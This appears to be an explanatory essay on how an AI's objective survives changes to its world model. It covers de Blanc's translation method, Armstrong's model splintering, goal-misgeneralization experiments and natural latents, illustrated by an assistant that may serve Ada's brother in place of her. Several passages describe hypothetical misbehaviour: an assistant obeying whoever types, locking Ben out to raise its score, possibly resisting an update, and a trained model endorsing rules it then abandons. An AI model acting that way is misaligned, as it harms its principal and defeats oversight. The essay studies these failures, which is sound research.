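De Blanc tested the method on the agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into the end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. These are the matrices for the four-cell corridor it believes in at first:

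| | In cell 1 | In cell 2 | In cell 3 | In cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T₀ᴸ** (moves left): reaches cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reaches cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| reaches cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| reaches cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **T₀ᴿ** (moves right): reaches cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reaches cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reaches cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reaches cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **A₀** (observes): left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
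| neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrices for the five-cell corridor follow the same pattern, but with three middle cells that look alike instead of two.

De Blanc's program started from random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and kept making small changes that reduced the total. This kind of search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and the program found several. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

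| φ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction was:

| φ⁻¹ | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
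| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the translated ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is the intuitive result.

This works because the agent can see the end of the corridor. Only the fifth cell of the new model and the fourth cell of the old model produce the observation "right end". If φ matched the fifth cell with any other old cell, the divergence would be infinite.

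The translation is much less accurate in the middle. An agent that moves left from the third of five cells always reaches the second. To predict this move with the old model, φ first maps the third cell to about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. After a step left in the old model and the translation back, the prediction is 51% for the first cell, 35% for the second and 13% for the third. The error does no harm here, because all three cells have a utility of zero. But if the agent's goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the new middle cell would have a utility of about 0.5 because the corridor turned out to be longer.

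De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. For example, a model that tracks 30 independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so φ would need about a billion billion entries to connect two such models. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

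In the discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thinks changes of ontology raise so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asks why the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical: in the coin example, swapping p and q changes the result from 0.51 to 0.37. De Blanc specifies which distribution counts as the true one, so the total is well defined, but he doesn't explain why he chose this measure. The choice matters because the divergence penalizes a translation heavily for ruling out something that happens and only mildly for being vague.

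### Ada and Ben

Each model of the corridor has only one right-hand end. Ada's assistant faces a harder case if her brother fits the role of operator equally well.

Suppose the old model has two states, "operator pleased", with utility 1, and "operator displeased", with utility 0. A pleased operator always sends a thank-you message and a displeased one always sends a complaint. The operator is pleased at the next step with probability 0.9 if the assistant does its task, and 0.2 if it ignores the task.

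The new model has four states, because either Ada or Ben is at the terminal and whoever is there can be pleased or displeased. At each step, Ada and Ben are equally likely to be at the terminal, whoever was there before. Both react to the assistant exactly as the old operator did and send the same messages.

Start with the observations. The old output matrix A₀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged, so A₀φ is just φ. The term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) can then be zero only if φ equals the new output matrix A₁:

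| φ | Ada pleased | Ada displeased | Ben pleased | Ben displeased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator pleased | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator displeased | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the other direction, let φ⁻¹ divide each old state equally between Ada and Ben, so that "operator pleased" becomes "Ada pleased" or "Ben pleased" with probability 0.5 each. Suppose Ada is pleased and the assistant does its next task. In the new model, the four states then have probabilities (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05). Going through the old model, φ translates "Ada pleased" as "operator pleased", doing the task gives (0.9, 0.1), and φ⁻¹ turns this into (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05), so the predictions match. They also match from the other three states, when the assistant ignores the task, and in the opposite direction. Every term in the total is therefore zero. Since a divergence can't be negative, this is the best possible result,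 and any other φ would do worse.

The translated utility function is:

U₁ = (1, 0) × φ = (1, 0, 1, 0)

The assistant now serves whoever is at the terminal. If Ben asks for a copy of Ada's bank statements, the assistant scores just as well by pleasing him as by pleasing her.

Ada would presumably prefer something closer to (1, 0, 0, 0). To produce that, φ would have to translate "Ben pleased" as "operator displeased". In the old model, a displeased operator never sends thanks, but Ben does when he is pleased, so the method would give this translation an infinite divergence, the worst possible score.

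### What would tell them apart

A different measure of divergence wouldn't help. If Ada and Ben swapped places in the new model, all its matrices would stay the same, so nothing in their structure could favor Ada. De Blanc's first condition also rules out using the labels "Ada" and "Ben". A method that relies on structure alone must either treat them equally or choose between them arbitrarily. The rule in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* also treats them equally. It must give "Ada pleased" and "Ben pleased" the same reward because no experiment the assistant could do in this model distinguishes them.

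In reality, Ada and Ben would behave differently, which would break the symmetry, but not necessarily in Ada's favor. The method would tend to match "the operator" with whoever behaved more like the operator in the old model. If the assistant had learned that model during a month when Ben did most of the typing, the method would favor Ben.

The assistant needs a way to tell Ada and Ben apart, and it needs to know which of them is its principal. A fingerprint reader would help it tell them apart, but an assistant with a fingerprint reader could just as easily serve Ben. Information about which of them is the principal has to come from outside the two models, for example from a record of the fingerprint the owner registered when she set up the assistant. As it stands, De Blanc's method can't use either kind of information, because it keeps the observations fixed and works only from the old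 utility function.

With both pieces of information, the developers could give the assistant the utility function (1, 0, 0, 0). But then every state with Ben at the terminal would score as badly as one in which Ada is displeased, and the assistant could raise its score by locking Ben out. Ada still wants things when she isn't typing, and the four-state model has no variable for what she wants then. The developers would have to add one before they could write the right objective.

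The method also can't report that nothing matches. Each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state gets some old meaning, however bad the fit. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a design that can fail more visibly. The designer writes a specification of the relevant objects, and the agent looks for structures in its learned model that match it. If it finds none, the agent either fails or keeps searching its environment. Ada would be better off with an assistant that stopped because it couldn't find her than with one that chose Ben instead.

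### What decision theory says about new possibilities

Economists and philosophers study a related problem, called growing awareness, of how people should revise their beliefs and preferences when they discover possibilities they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability among possibilities the person has already considered. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

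*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) derives the rule that new possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Ada sent a message from work and a 40% chance that she sent it from home. It then discovers that Ben could have sent it and gives that a probability of 25%, a figure the rule doesn't determine. The old possibilities should fall to 45% and 30%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

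Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how people rank gambles over outcomes they already knew about, so the new utility function agrees with the old one on those outcomes. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that research on games with unawareness makes the same assumption implicitly. Karni and Vierø take the person's preferences after the discovery as given, and derive the utility of a new outcome from those preferences rather than from the old utilities. This is reasonable for Columbus, who could ask himself how he felt about the continent. But the assistant has no preferences outside its utility function, which is what its developers are trying to extend.

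Later work relaxes parts of the theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities, which brings the theory closer to covering cases where a new ontology replaces the old one. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine, and who assign a utility to those outcomes in advance. Developers could use this idea to make an assistant cautious by assigning a low utility to anything its model doesn't cover, but the assistant would then treat harmless surprises the same as dangerous ones.

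Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the old ratios is not a general requirement of rationality. They imagine someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and who concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise party. The person was already aware that the two might be having an affair or might just be friends, but an affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship because the new possibility changes what the evidence supports.

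Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani that is even closer to Ada's case. You are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 50% each. Then you realize that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The probability of heads should stay at 50%, and the probability of the lion should fall. If you gave Stonehenge 10% and kept heads and the lion equally likely, heads and the lion would each fall to 45%, implying that a fair coin lands tails 55% of the time.

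In the assistant's old model, "the operator" and "Ada" were interchangeable, as tails and the lion were for you. Once the operator might be Ben, the assistant can be as confident as before that the operator is pleased, but it should be less confident that Ada is. The utility of 1 could likewise belong to the operator being pleased or to Ada being pleased. The translation φ assigns it to the operator, but Ada meant herself. The old model can't show which is right, because it couldn't represent the difference.

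Steele and Stefánsson take people's basic values as given, but they propose a constraint on preferences. If you expect only to become aware of more possibilities, you shouldn't predict that your ranking of two actions will change. If you did, you would be willing to pay now to stop yourself from choosing differently later, which means paying to act on less information. The constraint doesn't apply to experiences that transform a person's fundamental values. If the assistant could foresee that a bad translation procedure would redirect its objective from Ada to whoever was at the terminal when its model was updated, it might have a reason to resist the update before anyone used the procedure.

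*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) deals more directly with utilities. It describes an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They see dividing it as a pure conflict until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. This refines the option "divide the orange" into several more specific options. London and Mohseni require that an option's utility before refinement equal its expected utility afterward, but the more specific options can differ in utility.

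Apply this to pleasing the operator, which had a utility of 1. If Ada and Ben are equally likely to be at the terminal, and the assistant already knows how the refinement will turn out, then:

0.5 × U(Ada pleased) + 0.5 × U(Ben pleased) = 1

A utility of 1 for each of them satisfies the equation, and so does 2 for Ada and 0 for Ben, or 3 for Ada and −1 for Ben. The old utility determines the average but not how to divide it between Ada and Ben. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by pausing to refine its values before it acts. The arborist and the baker can do this by thinking about what they want the orange for. The assistant can't work out the division by thinking about "operator pleased", so it would have to ask Ada or consult a record of whom she set it up to serve.

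## What happens when "the human" splits into several things?

"The operator" looked like one thing to the assistant because all its evidence about the operator came from Ada. Once Ben appears, the same entry has two possible successors. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering, in which a concept becomes ambiguous because features that used to go together no longer do.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and the other signs of death came with it, as the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and patients whose hearts had stopped were walking around a day later. A police AI using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. We now mostly define death as brain death,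 and we would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

Franklin and colleagues think that every concept outside mathematics can splinter in this way, because each one refers to a collection of correlated features. If an AI's objective includes such a concept, several versions of the objective may fit all the old cases but score the new ones differently.

### Armstrong's formalism

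Armstrong originally described a model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, notes that his later posts drop the environments as a separate item. The version in *Generalised models* is:

M = (F, Q)

F is the set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. A possible world is a combination of values for those features, and Q gives each world a probability. In one example, pressure and volume each range from 1 to 4, and temperature is their product. Q gives each of the 16 combinations that obey this law a probability of 1/16. A world with a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 7 gets zero. The model doesn't contain the law as an equation, but anyone could recover it by looking at which worlds have nonzero probability.

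Armstrong compares an old model with a new one using a relation r, which links each old world to the new worlds it could correspond to. In a refinement, one old world can link to several new ones. Suppose the assistant's old model gives a 60% chance that the operator sends a message in the next hour and a 40% chance of no message. The new model gives a 50% chance of a message from Ada, 10% of a message from Ben and 40% of no message. The old world "the operator sends a message" links to both the world where Ada sends a message and the world where Ben does.

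The models fit together here because 50% and 10% add up to the old 60%. When they don't fit, Armstrong measures the mismatch by the smallest total change to the two distributions that would make them fit:

L(r) = min [ Σ |Q₀ − Q₀′| + Σ |Q₁ − Q₁′| ]

Q₀ and Q₁ are the old and new distributions, and Q₀′ and Q₁′ are adjusted versions that match exactly. If the new model assigned 20% to Ben and 30% to no message, L would be 0.2, because the chance of a message and the chance of no message would each be off by 0.1.

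Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, proposes L as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. L grows when the two models make different predictions, and it accounts for how likely those situations are. Armstrong points out that L does not measure whether the new model represents the world in a completely different way, and suggests measuring that separately, by how hard it is to express the old predictions in terms of the new features.

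In the first version of the example, L is zero even though "do what the operator asks" could now mean doing what Ada asks or what Ben asks. De Blanc's measure does not detect this ambiguity either.

The category theorist makes a more basic complaint, that none of the conditions Armstrong considers imposing on a relation between models captures the kinds of update that matter for splintering. The theorist suggests replacing the yes-or-no links with probabilities, which would bring the formalism closer to de Blanc's φ. The formalism provides a clear vocabulary for splintering but not yet a way to detect it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong himself doubts that it is the ideal formalism and doesn't know whether it is useful except as a thinking tool.

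### Strange inputs and changed models

Suppose Ada has a cold and calls the assistant with a hoarse voice. The assistant has never heard her sound like this, but its model has the same features as yesterday, so it only has to decide whether the voice is close enough to Ada's. Machine-learning researchers call the hoarse voice an out-of-distribution input.

The assistant might also reorganize its model to save computation, even when it has received no new input. If the new model separates an account from the person typing into it, the objective becomes ambiguous.

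Armstrong places both cases on a continuum that runs from a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, to changes of ontology after which it may be unclear what to do. Grouping them this way makes sense if the AI is already confused, because it can wait or ask for help in either case. The distinction matters more for preventing the confusion. A monitor for unusual inputs might catch the hoarse voice but would miss the quiet afternoon. To catch the second case, developers need a check that runs whenever the model changes.

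Even that check can fail if it compares each version of the model only with the one before. For example, one update might add accounts to the model, so that "the operator" naturally becomes "the owner of the account". If the next update adds voices, "the owner of the account" still has the same meaning, so nothing seems to need reinterpreting. But if the assistant went back to its original training data, it would find that "the person with this voice" fits just as well.

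### Four descriptions of Ada

During the assistant's training, Ada typed the instructions, owned the account, was the voice on the phone and bore the consequences of mistakes. The objective "serve whoever types" therefore fits every instruction in the training log, and so do objectives based on the other three features. Another 10,000 instructions of the same kind would not help to choose between the four objectives.

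Three situations would.

Ada goes into the hospital for a week and asks Ben to answer her mail. He uses her account to tell her AI assistant to give notice on her apartment. When the assistant calls her phone to confirm, Ben answers.

Some months later, Ada installs a travel-booking AI that can write from her account. It instructs the assistant to pay a $400 hotel deposit.

Then Ada's mother needs care. Ada types an instruction to book a room in a nursing home that her mother dislikes, and confirms it by phone.

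| The assistant serves | Fit with the training log | Ben gives notice | The travel AI wants a deposit | Ada books the nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever types | 1,000 of 1,000 | Gives notice, to please Ben | Pays, to satisfy the travel AI | Books the room |
| The owner of the account | 1,000 of 1,000 | Checks with Ada | Checks with Ada | Books the room |
| Whoever speaks on the phone | 1,000 of 1,000 | Gives notice, to please Ben | Does nothing, since nobody has called | Books the room |
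| Whoever bears the consequences | 1,000 of 1,000 | Checks with Ada | Checks with Ada | Asks her mother |

Any two of these descriptions lead to different behavior in at least one of the situations. The owner of the account is Ada in all three, but if she later gave Ben her old laptop and the account with it, an assistant built to serve the owner would serve him instead of her.

Picking out Ada is also not enough to handle Ben's message properly. She did ask him to answer her mail, and that would be little help if the assistant called the hospital about every reply. She would probably want it to accept his note to the dentist but question his notice to the landlord. None of the four descriptions covers the limits of his authority.

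The assistant's new model might still contain a single variable that explains all four features, and the theorems about natural latents concern when such a variable carries over. Developers would then have to ensure the objective was attached to that variable and not to one of the features.

### Goal misgeneralization

If the assistant settles on the wrong description and acts on it competently, that is goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal a developer or user gives the system is itself an imperfect proxy. Ada's developers may have rewarded exactly the right behavior 1,000 times and still ended up with an assistant that serves whoever is typing.

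*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. A lemma shows that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective in new situations. This establishes the risk, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

The best-known experiments use a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it, agents would miss the coin and continue to the end of the level. They had learned to play well, but for the wrong goal. The failure became less common as the researchers placed the coin at random in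 more of the training levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level, and this small amount of variety was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere. This is encouraging for Ada's developers, who could add some examples in which Ben types and the assistant consults Ada. But the assistant has to serve a particular person, whereas the agent could take any coin. The assistant might learn from these examples only to be careful with Ben, and still take orders from someone else, such as a cousin.

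A newer approach, from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), automatically selects training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that always runs right has low regret when the coin is on the right and high regret when it is elsewhere. Training therefore concentrates on levels that separate running right from getting the coin, and this reduced misgeneralization. Selecting levels by low expected scores is less reliable, because even a perfect player would score low on some levels.

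To calculate regret, though, the developers need the true reward for every level. They could supply it for a level with Ben at the keyboard, since they know that Ada is the principal, but not for one that depends on a distinction that will appear only in a future model of the world.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is based on the premise that training will never cover everything. The AI generates several ways to extend its objective to new situations and looks for cases in which they conflict. It then acts conservatively or asks a person which extension is right.

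Generating the candidates is hard because almost any set of examples fits a huge number of them. Armstrong discusses images that show one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a classifier could rely on any curve in either of them. Additional unlabeled images narrow down the candidates. If many of these images show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit". If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different candidates become relevant.

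Ada's assistant could use its unlabeled records in the same way. Messages that Ben typed from her account would suggest that the typist and the account's owner are different people. But if the records contain no cloned voices, they would give the assistant no reason to separate Ada from her voice before the first scam call.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that there will be too many candidates. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it high forever, or only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong would ignore the second unless something in the person's behavior gave evidence for it, just as scientists ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday. That seems right for the bank balance, but the four descriptions of Ada are harder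 to dismiss because each is a natural reading of the training log.

Once the AI has its candidates, it needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Armstrong suggests, among other options, adding the logarithms of the candidates' scores, which penalizes any action that some candidate rates very badly. Suppose the assistant handling Ben's instruction to give notice is undecided between the typist and the account owner. Giving notice scores 1 for the typist and 0.1 for the owner, while asking the landlord for another week scores 0.5 for both. An assistant that averages the scores gives notice, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. With logarithms, giving notice totals ln 1 + ln 0.1 = −2.3 and asking for a week totals 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.4, so the assistant asks for the week.

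Armstrong describes conservative combination as more of a placeholder than a full method, and accepts that it doesn't work when the candidates want opposite things. When the candidates are people, they often will. If a thief types a request for Ada's bank statements, the typist wants the assistant to send them, and Ada, the account owner, wants it to keep them private. Sending half of them wouldn't solve the problem. Even when a compromise exists, the assistant reaches it by giving weight to what the thief wants, although it is meant to serve Ada.

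### Testing the remedy

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes an image dataset that Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built to test the first step. In the labeled images, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and other faces have "SAD". Some of the unlabeled images show a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A person can then answer a single question to settle which one the developers meant.

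Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabeled images were in conflict, and averaged 0.903 over rates from 0% to 30%. Mostly random behavior can score 0.75, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. One commenter argued that the benchmark didn't really test how an AI handles unfamiliar situations, because an algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four groups and read off both classifiers. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model for spotting splintering in systems already in use. The benchmark's designers had also decided in advance that there were exactly two features to find, while nobody can tell Ada's assistant how many there are in her case.

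Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, moved on to an agent that acts. They first trained it in the usual way, with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from its first 50 steps in each. By comparing these with its training data, their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximized the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

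| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Averages both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Follows the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent can pick up more than half of the coins by accident, because they are in its way. Compared with that baseline, a single answer from a person made a real difference. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. We can't tell whether it lacked skill or still had the wrong goal, because there is no comparison agent trained on the true reward in these levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that mattered.

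Averaging works in CoinRun because the agent can collect the coin and then run to the wall. The person who chose between the images was also outside the game, so the agent never had to identify them. But Ada's assistant would have to ask one of the candidates it was trying to choose between, which brings back the regress of asking for clarification.

### Ambiguous training in language models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a much larger test of what happens when training is consistent with two motives. Their language models had to choose one of five ships for a trade route. Before training on this task, some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. In the main experiment, these documents came to 190 million tokens, or pieces of words.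 Every model then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the first group's model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second group's model chose profit 92% of the time. The task examples fit both motives equally well, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46%.

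Ada's training log is ambiguous in much the same way. Her developers could write documents explaining that the assistant serves Ada and not whoever has her phone, and the first result suggests that this might work. But real logs are rarely completely ambiguous. Perhaps Ben typed 2% of the messages, and the developers, who took him for Ada, rewarded the assistant for doing what he asked. Those few examples would all teach the assistant to serve whoever is typing, and they might outweigh the documents.

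Documents also worked less well for rules the task examples never illustrated. In a separate experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with general descriptions. For Ada, the cases that matter most may be ones her developers can't demonstrate because they don't yet have the concepts to describe them.

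The charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points when the model was trained on worked examples, but only 8 when it was trained with reinforcement learning and answered without reasoning first. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

The ship experiments differ from Ada's case because any dispatcher could adopt the policy of following a charter, whereas the assistant has to stay loyal to one individual. A closer test would train a model on two people who share an account and always agree, change how the model represents people, and only then let the two disagree. In CoinRun, the face images and the ship experiments, the features stopped occurring together in the data, but the researchers did not test whether a goal about one person survives a change in the categories that describe people.

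Such a test would have to look at what the assistant does, because its answers may not reveal the problem. In conversation, the charter model given the 164 conflicting examples could state the rules and endorsed them about as often as the one without them. But it was more likely than the other model to abandon the rules as following them required greater sacrifices. Ada's assistant could likewise tell her that it works for her alone, act accordingly on a dozen small errands, and then give up her apartment because Ben asked it to.

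## Which concepts are guaranteed to carry over to another model?

Developers who write an objective today can't inspect the model their AI will have in five years. De Blanc's map and Armstrong's relations both compare two existing models. Knowing in advance that certain concepts can be recovered from any later model, whatever categories it uses, would help developers more. They could then build the objective on those concepts and find them again in the model after each change.

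Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. One objection is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a point popularized by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) answer in *Natural Latents* that people manage to talk to each other anyway. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. So concepts often converge, but developers need to know which ones they can rely on to do so.

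### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, each with its own model of the same environment. For Ada's assistant, the two models can be the old one and the new one. Both assign the same probabilities to some set of observations with at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the messages the assistant receives on Monday and on Tuesday. The models can use entirely different latent variables, and they can differ on anything outside X₁ and X₂.

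The theorem measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. H(Y | X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still lacks about Y. It is zero if X determines Y.

A latent variable Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If a die may be loaded, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it suggests that the die favors sixes. Someone who already knows exactly how the die is loaded learns nothing about the next roll from the run. The mediation error of a latent Λ measures how far it falls short of this ideal, as the number of bits that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known.

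A latent is redundant if either observation alone determines it, so that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero. In a photo of a red bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows that the bicycle is red. An entropy above zero is the latent's redundancy error for that observation.

A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Anyone can estimate the temperature precisely from a single small region, so it is redundant. Once we know the temperature, learning how molecules move in one region doesn't help us predict how they move in a distant one, so the temperature also mediates.

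### Why natural latents can be translated

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the old model has a redundant latent, Λ′, and the new model has a mediating latent, Λ, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ must capture everything Monday and Tuesday have in common, which includes Λ′.

In the exact case, once the value of Λ is fixed, Monday's messages and Tuesday's are independent, so anything we work out from Monday's must be independent of anything we work out from Tuesday's. But we can work out Λ′ from either and get the same value both times, so Λ′ must be independent of itself. That is possible only if Λ′ never varies while Λ is fixed, so for each value of Λ there is just one possible value of Λ′.

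If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + redundancy errors of Λ′

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches usually give the same result, though not always if the coin is close to fair. On average, each batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the recorded result. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so it must determine that result to within about 0.12 bits.

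A natural latent is redundant, so by this theorem it can be recovered from any new latent that mediates. Conversely, a latent that mediates and is guaranteed to be recoverable from every other mediating latent must be natural. One new model's latent could be a copy of Monday's messages, and another's could be a copy of Tuesday's. Each copy mediates, because someone who has read a day's messages learns nothing more from reading them again. A latent that is recoverable from each copy can be worked out from either day's messages alone, so it is redundant by definition.

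The converse assumes that the old latent mediates. A commenter on *Natural Latents* points out that without this assumption, a constant would pass the test, because every model can recover a variable that never changes.

Wentworth and Lorell also give two reasons why minds might settle on natural latents on their own. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain how the observations are connected, which suits a system with limited capacity to store or pass on information. It also contains everything that each observation reveals by itself, which suits a system that must not depend on any one input. These arguments suggest what to expect, but the proofs don't cover them.

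### Ada on Monday and Tuesday

To test whether Ada is a natural latent, suppose the messages the assistant receives come from one of 1,024 equally likely people, so identifying the writer takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The same person writes on Monday and Tuesday, and each day's messages reveal who the writer is and whether they feel sociable or want to be left alone. The two moods are equally likely on Monday, and the writer's mood is the same on Tuesday with probability 0.9.

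Someone who knows Monday's mood still lacks this many bits about Tuesday's:

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

Tuesday's mood contains one bit in total, so the two moods share the other 0.53 bits. Including the writer's identity, the two days share 10.53 bits.

| Latent variable | Redundancy error, Monday | Redundancy error, Tuesday | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
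| Identity and Monday's mood | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

Identity is perfectly redundant, but it doesn't explain why a person tends to be sociable on Tuesday after being sociable on Monday. Adding Monday's mood to the latent explains this, but then Tuesday's messages alone are no longer enough to work out the latent.

No cleverer choice of latent avoids this. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives a rule that holds for any latent and any pair of observations:

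sum of redundancy errors = information in the latent − information shared by the observations + mediation error

For identity with Monday's mood, this gives 11 − 10.53 + 0 = 0.47. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) covers the case of a bit that flips with a probability of 0.1, just like the mood, and reports that the simplest variable that fully explains the connection contains 0.87 bits. With that variable in place of Monday's mood, the redundancy errors would still add up to 10.87 − 10.53 = 0.34 bits. (The rule counts an error as whatever the other day's messages would add to our knowledge of the latent. For the two latents in the table, this is the same as the definition above.)

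Suppose an objective refers to the writer's identity. The new model may describe the writer in ways nobody anticipated, but if its latent mediates, that latent determines exactly who the writer is. Identity doesn't need to mediate, because the theorem only requires the old latent to be redundant.

Now suppose the objective refers to Ada in her Monday mood, when she wanted the assistant to accept every invitation. The new model might keep only what Tuesday's messages revealed. The assistant can correctly guess Monday's mood from Tuesday's 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, it attributes to her the opposite of what she wanted.

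So the theorem favors an objective that stores who Ada is and has the AI learn afresh what she wants. This is roughly how intent alignment is supposed to work, and the theorem is this line of research's best formal support for the idea.

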